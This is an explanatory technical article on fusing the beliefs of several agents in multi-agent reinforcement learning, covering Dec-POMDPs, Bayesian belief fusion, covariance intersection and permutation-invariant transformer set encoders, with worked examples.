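# Combining the Beliefs of Many Agents with Permutation-Invariant Transformers

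## Many agents, partial views and the problem of ordering

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, such as robots, vehicles or players in a game, to act in a shared world. Each agent usually observes only part of that world and has to guess the rest. It can often guess and act better if it considers what the other agents believe. A fusion module is the part of a neural network that combines those beliefs. It takes one list of numbers per agent, representing what that agent believes, and outputs a single summary of fixed size. Many fusion modules are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but without the position information that language models use to track word order. Identical robots in a team have no natural order, so the summary of their beliefs should not depend on the order in which they are listed.

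Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, an agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be negative. The aim is to find a policy, or rule for picking actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If the agent can observe the whole state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent gains nothing by remembering the past.

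### Three robots, three landmarks

Three identical robots, A, B and C, share a floor with three landmarks, and the team earns its reward by having a robot on every landmark. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) uses a simulated task of this kind, called cooperative navigation, because each agent has to act on where the other agents and the landmarks are. If we also assume that the sensors reach only a few metres, A can see a free landmark to the west without knowing whether C, out of range, is already heading there.

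The standard model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, motivate it with two robots pushing a box. Talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so between messages each must act on its own sensor readings. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the model as a tuple which, with a small change of symbols, reads

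$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle.$$

- $I$ is the set of $N$ agents, here the three robots.
- $S$ is the set of states, here the positions of all robots and landmarks, with a distribution $b_0$ over starting states.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, for instance a step in one of four directions or no step. A joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ holds one action per agent.
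- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, here whatever lies within sensor range.
- $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
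- $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

A solution gives each agent a local policy that maps only that agent's own history of actions and observations, $h_i$, to an action. With a single agent, the model reduces to an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

The restriction to local histories makes the problem far harder. Amato gives a formula for the number of policies a brute-force search would have to try. With two actions and two observations, an agent that acts three times can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and a team of three has about 2.1 million joint policies. With a fourth step, the team has about 35 trillion. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can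 solve it. Exact algorithms most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical systems therefore learn approximate policies.

### What a single agent should remember

An agent with a partial view needs memory. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates this with a world of two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of $r$, and the other action leaves it in place and gives $-r$. The rewarded action differs between the states. With $r = 1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that could observe the state would collect a total discounted reward of 10. Without memory, always taking the same action yields −8 even if the first step is rewarded, and tossing a coin at every step yields 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and get at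 least 8.

Storing the whole history would work, but the history grows without limit. The compact alternative is the belief state: a probability distribution $b$ over the hidden state of the world, given everything the agent has observed. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, derive its update from Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

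$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probabilities of the next state by applying the world's dynamics to the old probabilities. The factor $O(o \mid s', a)$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others, and the denominator rescales the result to sum to 1.

Their worked example is a corridor of four cells, with the goal in cell 3. The agent can recognise the goal when it stands there, but the other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall stops any move beyond the ends. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4 and moves east. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four cells. The agent does not see the goal, so the probability of cell 3 becomes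 zero and the others rescale to 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the probability of cell 4 has risen from 1/3 to 0.736.

For a single agent, the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the history adds nothing to it. This is because future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the present state, and the belief gives the probability of every possible present state. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so the partially observable problem becomes an ordinary MDP with beliefs in place of states. A cruder summary, such as the single most probable state, is not enough in general. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a lost robot may do best to stop and read a sign, which it can determine only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty.

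The exact update needs $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent rarely has. Amato notes that reinforcement learning methods therefore seldom compute beliefs, and commonly use a recurrent network, which compresses the history into a running list of numbers. A learned list used in place of a belief state is a belief vector.

### Why a belief about the world is not enough for a team

The sufficiency argument fails once other agents act on their own histories. Whether robot A should head west depends on what C will do, which depends on what C has observed and what C expects of A. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states formally that to predict the future, an agent needs a joint belief over the state and the other agents' histories, and that the others' beliefs about its own history also matter. This hierarchy of beliefs has no end, and in general no finite sufficient statistic exists.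 The paper identifies this regress as the structural reason for the jump in complexity that Bernstein and colleagues proved. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) likewise states that beliefs about the environment alone are insufficient when teammates hold private information.

Free and instant communication would dissolve the difficulty. If the robots shared every action and observation, one belief could serve the whole team. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) gives its update as

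$$b'(s') = \eta\, O(\mathbf{o} \mid s', \mathbf{a}) \sum_{s} T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')\, b(s),$$

with $\eta$ as the rescaling constant. It is the single-agent formula with the joint action and joint observation in place of one agent's own. Real teams fall somewhere between this ideal and silence. Their members hold different beliefs because they observe different parts of the world, and, as *When to Communicate* (2026) argues, that difference is what makes communication valuable. Exchanging belief vectors is an attempt to recover part of the joint belief from short messages.

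### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative systems avoid part of the difficulty through centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training uses more information than the agents will have later. Training typically runs in a simulator, where the algorithm has access to all the observations and actions and sometimes to the true state. Afterwards each agent acts on its own history. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the term formally, and treats any information or coordination that is used in learning but absent at execution as centralised.

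A common form has two kinds of network. Each agent has a policy, or actor, and the team has a critic, which estimates the expected future reward during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the policy as $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$ and the critic as $V(s)$ or $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The critic is free to use everything because the agents discard it before they go to work. Its estimates steer the actors through the error

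$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next situation}) - V(\text{present situation}).$$

The algorithm makes the chosen action more likely when $\delta$ is positive, meaning the step went better than the critic predicted, and less likely when $\delta$ is negative. Errors in the critic's value estimates therefore cause the actors to learn the wrong behavior.

A fusion module in the critic requires no communication after training, whereas one in the policies requires the robots to exchange belief vectors while they act.

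Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call centralised training with decentralised execution the dominant paradigm in cooperative work, but note that its methods typically assume a fixed set of agents. One cause is the way many critics receive their input.

### One situation, six inputs

The obvious way to give a network the data from three robots is to write it in a list, one robot after another. If each robot contributes $d$ numbers, the list has $3d$ entries, and the network's first layer has a separate weight for each entry. Each weight is tied to a position in the list, regardless of what the robots are doing.

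In a toy example, three robots each report their distance to the nearest landmark: 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The critic adds 0.5 times the first entry, 0.3 times the second and 0.2 times the third. It returns 2.3 for ABC, 2.2 for ACB, 2.1 for BAC, 1.9 for BCA, 1.8 for CAB and 1.7 for CBA. The state is the same each time, but the 3! = 6 orderings produce six different values. *PIC* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2019) identified this fault in the concatenated critics of the time. Such a network has to learn from data that all the orderings mean the same thing, and $N$ agents have $N!$ orderings, which is 24 for four agents and more than 3.6 million for ten.

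Keeping the list in a fixed order, with A always first, does not solve this problem, because the robots move and A and B will eventually swap positions. If the robots are identical, the situation is the same as before, but a network that takes concatenated inputs receives a new input, and what it learned from the old arrangement may not carry over.

The network also fails when a fourth robot joins, because the list grows to $4d$ entries and a first layer built for $3d$ has no weights for the extra ones. A designer could reserve an empty slot and fill it with zeros during training, but the weights for that slot would receive no learning signal from the data and would still be untrained when the fourth robot arrived.

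### Invariance and equivariance

Two definitions state what a better network should do. Stack the data into a matrix $X$ with one row per agent, so that row $i$ is agent $i$'s belief vector. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the rows. For three robots, the matrix that exchanges A and B is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A function $f$ is permutation invariant if, for every $P$,

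$$f(PX) = f(X),$$

so that reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged. It is permutation equivariant if, for every $P$,

$$f(PX) = P f(X),$$

so that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else.

The value of the team's situation is one number for everybody, so it should be invariant, while the actions should be equivariant. Suppose the policy network receives the robots in the order A, B, C and outputs the commands east, north, stay. If the order changes to B, A, C, the output should become north, east, stay, so that each robot still receives its own command. An invariant network would output east, north, stay again, giving B the command meant for A. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) builds the same division into its agents for the symmetries of its own problem, with an equivariant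 output layer for the policy and an invariant one for the value. A fusion module's summary should be invariant, like the value, because it describes the team as a whole.

Simple invariant functions are easy to find. *PLATO* (2026), a method for teams whose members and tasks come and go, describes the agents present by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each feature. The mean is invariant because permuting the agents only reorders the terms of a sum, which leaves the total unchanged. With $d$ features per agent, the four statistics give $4d$ numbers for any team size, so the layers that follow can keep the same shape.

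Statistics of the raw data ignore how the agents stand in relation to one another. Liu and colleagues therefore place equivariant layers before the step that collapses the set. In each layer the new vector for agent $i$ is

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big( h_i W_{\text{self}} + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j \neq i} h_j W_{\text{other}} \Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry. All agents share the two weight matrices, so no weight belongs to a place in the list, and the number of weights stays the same as the team grows. Average or maximum pooling then reduces the set of vectors to one. The combination is invariant, because for an equivariant layer $f$

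$$\text{pool}(f(PX)) = \text{pool}(P f(X)) = \text{pool}(f(X)).$$

Transformer fusion modules can follow the same plan. Self-attention, which updates each vector using a weighted average over the whole set, is equivariant as long as the network adds no information about position.

All of this assumes that the agents are exchangeable, meaning they can swap places without changing how the world evolves or what reward the team gets. If C were much slower than A and B, having C far from the last free landmark would be worse than having A equally far from it, and a critic that could not distinguish the two situations would be wrong about one of them. Liu and colleagues handle mixed teams by appending a group label, such as "slow", to each agent's row, so the label stays with the agent wherever its row appears in the list.

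## Where agents' beliefs come from and what exact fusion requires

A fusion module can only combine what the belief vectors contain. A recurrent network trained on reward alone keeps whatever information helped it earn reward. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, object that reward is a poor signal for learning the environment's hidden state and gives the network no measure of its own uncertainty. The usual remedy is to also train the network to predict that hidden state directly.

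### Training a network to hold a belief

Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a recurrent network that computes a new belief vector from the previous one and the latest observation:

$$\hat b_t = f_\theta(\hat b_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A second network, the decoder, turns the vector into a probability distribution over hidden states, $p_\phi(s \mid \hat b_t)$. The training algorithm has access to the true states after the fact, and it adjusts both networks to minimise

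$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\phi(s_t \mid \hat b_t).$$

This loss is smallest when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose robot A has had the same history many times, and the landmark to the west was free in 70% of those cases. A decoder that outputs 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for an output of 0.5 and 0.765 for an overconfident 0.9. With enough data and a large enough network, the decoded distribution therefore approaches the belief state that Bayes' rule would give, although nobody has written down $T$ or $O$. The belief vector does not have to be a list of probabilities, as long as the decoder can recover them from it.

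Moreno and colleagues tested the method in a competitive game. Two players walk around a small grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and each does better by holding the counter to what the opponent holds. The researchers hand-picked the players' item counts as the hidden facts to predict. Agents with this belief training earned more reward than agents with the same architecture without it. They also earned more than agents that learned to predict the opponent's actions and observations, so the choice of prediction target seems to matter a good deal.

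The same paper extends the method to beliefs about beliefs. To train agent $i$ to model what agent $j$ believes, the algorithm runs $i$'s own network on $j$'s history, draws $K$ sample states from the resulting belief, and trains $i$ to predict the whole collection from its own history. A small game shows why one sample is too few. The first player faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize, and may listen before opening one. Each time the player listens, there is a 50% chance of a growl that reveals the tiger's door. The second player hears whether there was a growl, but not where it came from, and has to guess whether the first will now open a door. After a growl the first player is certain, so ten samples from that player's belief all place the tiger behind the same door. After silence the belief is 50–50, and the probability that all ten samples place the tiger behind the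 left door is only 1 in 1,024. A single sample is equally likely to place the tiger behind either door in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the first player is certain. In the experiments the second player solved the game with $K = 10$ and failed with $K = 1$. Computation grows as $(NK)^l$ for beliefs of order $l$.

Pritz and Leung split the training into two stages. Agents first act at random while the true state is available, and each agent uses these episodes to train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates a plausible state from the agent's history and a random code. The agents then use reinforcement learning without access to the true state. Each agent draws several outputs from its autoencoder, each with a mean and a variance, and averages them into its belief vector. The method ended with higher returns than two recurrent baselines in three of four grid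 worlds, over three random seeds.

One of these worlds has treasure chests in three corners, only one of which holds a reward, and an oracle in the fourth corner that reveals the correct chest. Before an agent consulted the oracle, the belief's mean lay near the midpoint of the three chests, with a wide spread. Afterwards, it pointed to the correct corner. No chest is at the midpoint, so a vector of means and variances showed that the agent was unsure but not that there were exactly three candidates.

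The method did poorly in the fourth world, where only two of ten agents knew which of six fields yielded more. The other eight could find out only by watching where those two went. But all the agents had moved at random in pretraining, so their movements carried no information about the fields. The baselines also failed in this world. Inferring teammates' beliefs from their actions is a separate technique, covered in the section on fusion systems.

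A third approach trains the prediction alongside the policy and lets messages feed into it. In the method of Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent updates a hidden state from its observation and from an attention-weighted sum of its teammates' messages. A decoder predicts every agent's motion and future reward from that hidden state, and the total loss is

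$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the squared error of these predictions. The decoder is needed only in training. In a grid game, five predators with a 3×3 field of view look for a motionless prey among ten obstacles. Teams trained with both predictions took 22.2 steps on average, against 39.4 with neither. Leaving out only the motion prediction gave 36.9 steps, and leaving out only the reward prediction gave 24.5. In a simulated football task the success rate was 84% with both and 8% with neither. Huang and colleagues explain the gain by noting that facts about teammates may not affect an agent's own reward directly, so reward alone gives the network little reason to keep them.

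Squared error is a weaker training signal than the logarithmic loss. Its best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes, so a teammate equally likely to go left or right gets a predicted motion near zero. This may be why the predicted movements in Huang and colleagues' visualisations shrank when no new information had arrived for a while. Their agents also send the whole hidden state as the message. That state already mixes the sender's own observations with everything it has received, which causes problems when evidence has to be added up.

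### Beliefs that form without a belief task

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained small transformers only to predict the next symbol in a record of interacting agents' behaviour. The agents were random automata with hidden memory states, and each agent's outputs served as another's inputs. An ideal observer of the record would hold a belief about every agent's memory state. A linear probe, a matrix that maps the transformer's internal activations to these ideal beliefs, recovered them almost perfectly ($R^2 \geq 0.992$, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then overwrote the part of the activations that held the belief about one agent with a belief from a different record. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those Bayes' rule gives for the edited belief, so it was using these representations to predict.

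These are an observer's beliefs about the agents, not the agents' own beliefs about a shared world. The result is still relevant to fusion because of how the transformers stored these beliefs. In one experiment, each agent had nine possible configurations, so a belief about one agent takes eight numbers. A joint distribution over five agents takes $9^5 - 1 = 59{,}048$ numbers, whereas five separate beliefs take 40. With three to five agents, the activations closely matched the compact form, which has a separate belief for each agent.

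Keeping a separate belief for each agent loses no information only if the agents start out uncorrelated and the observer sees every action. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions in another experiment, the ideal belief could no longer be split by agent, and its dimension rose from 8 to about 22. The transformers also used more dimensions in all ten comparisons. These results come from small models and synthetic data with known answers, and the overwriting did not work for every process the team tried.

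### The exact rule for independent evidence

If every agent has learned a correct belief, there is an exact answer for the fused belief, provided that all agents start from the same prior $p(s)$ and their observations are independent given the state. This independence means that once the state is known, one agent's observation gives no further information about another's.

By Bayes' rule, agent $i$'s belief after observing $o_i$ is $b_i(s) \propto p(s)\,p(o_i \mid s)$. Dividing the belief by the prior therefore recovers the agent's evidence, $p(o_i \mid s)$, up to a constant. Independence allows the evidence of all $N$ agents to be multiplied:

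$$b(s) \;\propto\; p(s)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(o_i \mid s) \;\propto\; p(s)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{b_i(s)}{p(s)} \;=\; \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{N} b_i(s)}{p(s)^{N-1}}.$$

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for continuous quantities. The division is needed because each of the $N$ beliefs already contains the prior, which should count only once.

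For a yes-or-no fact the rule is simplest in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Write $\ell_i$ for the logarithm of agent $i$'s odds and $\ell_0$ for that of the prior odds. Then

$$\ell = \ell_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \ell_0).$$

Each agent contributes the amount by which its evidence moved it away from the prior, and the contributions add up.

If the prior probability that the western landmark is free is 0.5, and robots A, B and C hold beliefs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 that it is free, their odds are 4, 7/3 and 3/2. The prior odds are 1, so the fused odds are 4 × 7/3 × 3/2 = 14 and the fused belief is 14/15, or 0.933. The plain average is 0.7, and no average can exceed its largest input. The exact answer is higher than any single robot's belief because three separate pieces of evidence point the same way.

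The fused belief depends strongly on the prior. If the prior had been 0.7, the same three beliefs would fuse to only 0.72, because B would have learned nothing from its observation and C's belief of 0.6 would reflect evidence against the landmark being free. With a prior of 0.2, they would fuse to 0.996. A fusion module that receives the beliefs without the prior has to learn the prior from training data, and will make errors if the prior changes.

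The log-odds formula is a sum, so it is permutation invariant and works for any team size. Koliander and colleagues show that the same pattern holds for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. For these distributions, each agent's observation reduces to a fixed-length list of numbers, and exact fusion mainly requires adding the lists. A module that averages the lists instead also needs $N$ to produce the exact result, and a later section proves that attention pooling loses such counts.

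Koliander and colleagues point out that a weighted average of probabilities is the right answer if exactly one of several models is correct and each model's weight is the probability that it is the correct one. This condition can hold for rival forecasters, but not for three robots that have each seen a different part of the same floor.

The independence condition can fail even when agents have separate sensors. Two robots can take independent readings of a stationary landmark. But if they track an object that moves unpredictably, their past readings both depend on where the object used to be. Knowing only its current position does not make the two robots' readings independent, so the product rule is no longer exact.

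### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose robots B and C both hold a belief of 0.8 that the landmark is free, again with a prior of 0.5. If each has taken its own reading, the fused odds are 4 × 4 = 16 and the belief should be 0.941. If C took no reading and is only repeating B's belief, there is one piece of evidence and the belief should stay at 0.8. The fusion module receives the pair (0.8, 0.8) in both cases. Any rule that depends only on the two beliefs gives the same output for both, so it must be wrong in at least one case. A larger network or more training data cannot change this. The inputs must also include information about where the evidence came from, such as an identifier for each reading, so that the module can count a reading only once even if both robots report it.

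The mistake compounds when agents talk repeatedly. If two agents each start at 0.6, receive no evidence, and treat each other's beliefs as fresh evidence, their log-odds double with every exchange, and their beliefs climb to 0.692, 0.835 and 0.962 in three rounds.

Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, produced this effect in simulation. Their agents search a graph of locations for an object, using a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and send each other their beliefs about where it is. In one run, two agents began with a slight belief in two locations, and their confidence in those locations rose even though the researchers kept them from gathering new evidence about the object's position. In another run, four agents began with a strong and false belief in one location. All of them eventually visited it, but the incoming messages outweighed their own failure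 to see the object there. Çatal and colleagues call the first effect an echo chamber and the second self-doubt.

They trace both effects to the prior. A belief combines the sender's prior with its evidence, so a receiver with a similar prior counts that prior twice. They fix this by sending only the likelihood of the latest observation, $p(o_i \mid s)$. With this change, both effects disappeared in reruns from the same starting points. Koliander and colleagues likewise note that a fusion centre can work equally well from likelihoods when the observations are independent.

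Across all combinations of starting positions and object locations, with five repetitions each, agents that sent likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that sent full beliefs. Both did better than agents that did not communicate. Double counting hurt performance in the runs that the researchers had set up with misleading priors, but a typical search apparently did not last long enough, or start badly enough, for it to matter. Even when agents send likelihoods, the receiver still counts a sensor reading twice if B and C both report its likelihood.

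The hidden-state messages of Huang and colleagues can have the same problem, because a robot may receive its own observation back in a teammate's message with nothing marking it as old. The network may learn during training to discount these repeated observations, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Exact fusion of overlapping evidence is possible in principle, but it requires the joint distribution of all observations given the state, which describes how the agents' errors are related. Koliander and colleagues give a procedure for this case. They warn that even a complete summary of each agent's own observations generally fails to capture the dependencies between agents, so fusing these summaries can give a worse result than fusing the raw observations.

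### Covariance intersection

Engineers who combine sensors have long had this problem and have a standard rule for when nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps. The rule applies to estimates of a quantity such as a position, each with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes its uncertainty. In one dimension, the covariance matrix is the variance.

The exact rule for fusing independent estimates adds their precisions, the inverses of their covariances. *State Estimation* (2026) describes how this rule fails when the estimates are not independent. For example, fusing an estimate with a copy of itself halves the stated covariance, although the copy adds no information. In another of its examples, two estimators take turns sending each other their estimates. If both start from the same estimate with variance 1, the stated variance falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/8 over the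 first four messages, while the actual error does not change.

Covariance intersection replaces the sum of the precisions by a weighted average:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \Sigma\left(\omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2\right),$$

with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The usual choice of $\omega$ makes the resulting covariance as small as possible, as measured by its trace or determinant. If the two original estimates do not understate their own errors, the fused estimate does not either, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds whatever the true correlation is.

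*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest example, two estimates that each have variance 1. Adding their precisions gives a fused variance of 1/2, while covariance intersection gives 1 for every choice of $\omega$. With equal weights, the fused mean is the midpoint of the two means, and if the errors have correlation $\rho$, its true variance is $(1 + \rho)/2$. This is 1/2 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, so the variance from covariance intersection is never too small, but it is twice the true variance when the errors are independent.

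Covariance intersection can improve on the individual estimates when they are precise in different directions. Suppose one robot locates an object with variance 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and a second robot has the reverse. With $\omega = 1/2$, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions, for a total of 3.2 against 5 for either robot alone. Independent fusion would give 0.8 in both directions. The difference comes from not knowing the correlation, and *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* gives this as a reason to measure the correlation where possible.

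For Gaussian beliefs, covariance intersection is a weighted geometric average of the probability distributions, with weights that sum to 1. For the robots' yes-or-no beliefs, this average turns (0.8, 0.8) into 0.8, which is right if the robots shared a reading but too cautious if they took separate ones. With equal weights, it turns 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.707, close to the plain average of 0.7 and far from the exact 0.933. A fusion module that averages behaves much like this cautious rule, in that it underuses independent evidence but repetition cannot inflate its confidence.

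Cautious fusion can also help when agents start with false beliefs. In *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe, 2026), an agent's belief is the set of states it still considers possible. When two agents meet, they both adopt the intersection of their sets if the sets are similar enough, and the union otherwise. A higher similarity threshold therefore leaves agents less certain after a disagreement. In populations with a strong initial bias towards false beliefs, some added imprecision improved accuracy across a range of learning conditions.

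A trained module can learn how much overlap is typical, so it need not follow either the exact rule or the cautious one. Suppose that in half of the training cases B and C share one reading that is right 80% of the time, and that in the other half each has its own, equally reliable reading. Among the cases in which both report 0.8, the landmark is free 85.7% of the time, so a module trained with the logarithmic loss should learn to output 0.857. That figure is right on average, but too high whenever the reading is shared and too low whenever the readings are separate. It also depends on the training mix, so the same output would be overconfident for a team whose robots work closer together or relay more of each other's messages.

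## Inside a transformer set encoder

A set encoder is a network that accepts any number of vectors in any order. The transformer version uses the layout from the first section, self-attention followed by pooling, and then a feed-forward network produces the summary. The simplest set encoder has the same overall plan but no attention.

### Deep Sets

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, build a set encoder from two ordinary networks and a sum:

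$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_N\}) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i)\Big).$$

The network $\phi$ processes each belief vector separately, with the same weights for every agent. The sum combines the results into one vector, which the second network, $\rho$, then processes. Because of the sum, $f$ is permutation invariant and works for any team size.

The exact rule for combining independent evidence has this form, so a network of this kind can learn it. For a yes-or-no fact, $\phi$ turns each belief into its log-odds minus the prior log-odds, and $\rho$ adds the prior log-odds back to the sum and converts the result into a probability.

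Zaheer and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant function can be written in this form if the elements come from a countable collection. For example, suppose each robot can report only "free", "taken" or "unknown", and $\phi$ maps these reports to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A sum of (2, 0, 1) then means that two robots reported "free" and one reported "unknown". The sum loses only the order of the reports, so $\rho$ can compute any function that does not depend on order. For real-valued elements, Zaheer and colleagues could prove the result only for sets of a fixed size. A later section covers how long the summed vector has to be in that case.

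Deep Sets also tests how well its design works on larger sets than it was trained on. The task was to add up a set of digits, with at most 10 digits per set in training and up to 100 in testing. The design stayed accurate on much longer inputs than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. When the digits were images of handwriting, accuracy fell as the sets grew, but mostly because of misread digits. With an error rate of about 1% per image, 40% of sets of 50 images contain at least one misread digit, which is close to the observed failure rate.

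The design's weakness is that $\phi$ never compares one agent's vector with another's. Zaheer and colleagues suggest placing equivariant layers before the sum. With one number per agent, a standard layer multiplies the list of $N$ numbers by an $N \times N$ weight matrix and applies a nonlinearity. They showed that this layer is equivariant exactly when all the diagonal weights are equal and all the off-diagonal weights are equal. For three robots, this leaves two free weights out of nine, one for the robot's own number and one shared by all its teammates. The layer of Liu and colleagues in the first section follows the same pattern. Robot A has to give B and C the same weight, even if B is beside the landmark that matters and C is at the other end of the floor.

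### Self-attention and why it is equivariant

Self-attention avoids this restriction by computing the weights from the vectors themselves. It multiplies each agent's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices, which all agents share, to produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V.$$

The query of agent $i$ and the key of agent $j$ determine a score, $s_{ij} = q_i k_j^\top / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the keys. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for agent $i$ is the weighted average of all the values:

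$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

For example, training could shape the matrices so that the query of a robot heading west produces high scores with the keys of robots near the western landmark. If only C is there, A's output will consist mostly of C's value. The factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors, which makes training more stable. Transformers usually run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and one more matrix combines the heads' outputs.

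To see that the operation is equivariant, stack the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with one row per agent, and let $S = QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$ be the matrix of scores. Reordering the agents replaces $X$ by $PX$, which turns $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. The new scores are

$$\frac{(PQ)(PK)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} = P S P^\top,$$

the same numbers as before with their rows and columns in the new order. The softmax works on each row separately and divides by a sum over that row, so reordering the scores only reorders the weights. Because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix,

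$$\text{Attn}(PX) = P\,\text{softmax}(S)\,P^\top P V = P\,\text{Attn}(X).$$

Attention pooling replaces the $N$ queries with a single learned query $q$, which stays the same for every input. The same steps give

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{q K^\top P^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) P V = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{q K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) P^\top P V = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{q K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) V,$$

so the pooled vector is invariant. Any number of self-attention layers followed by attention pooling is therefore invariant as well. *NMRTrans* (2026), which describes a system for working out molecular structures from the unordered peaks of NMR spectra, contains a similar proof.

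A learned query can also be used in invariant ways other than a softmax average. Soelch, Akhundov and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* that the result is invariant whenever the step that normalises the weights is equivariant and the step that combines the weighted vectors is invariant. The combining step could be a maximum, or the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which for $N$ identical numbers $x$ gives $x + \ln N$. This value grows with the number of agents, but each additional agent adds less than the one before.

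### One pooling step by hand

Suppose robots A, B and C have belief vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the learned query is (1, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, let the keys and values equal the belief vectors and omit the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each robot's score is then the first entry of its vector.

| Robot | Belief vector | Score | Exponential of score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.4223 |
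| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.1554 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.4223 |

The exponentials add up to 6.437, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The summary is

$$0.4223\,(1,0) + 0.1554\,(0,1) + 0.4223\,(1,1) = (0.845,\ 0.578).$$

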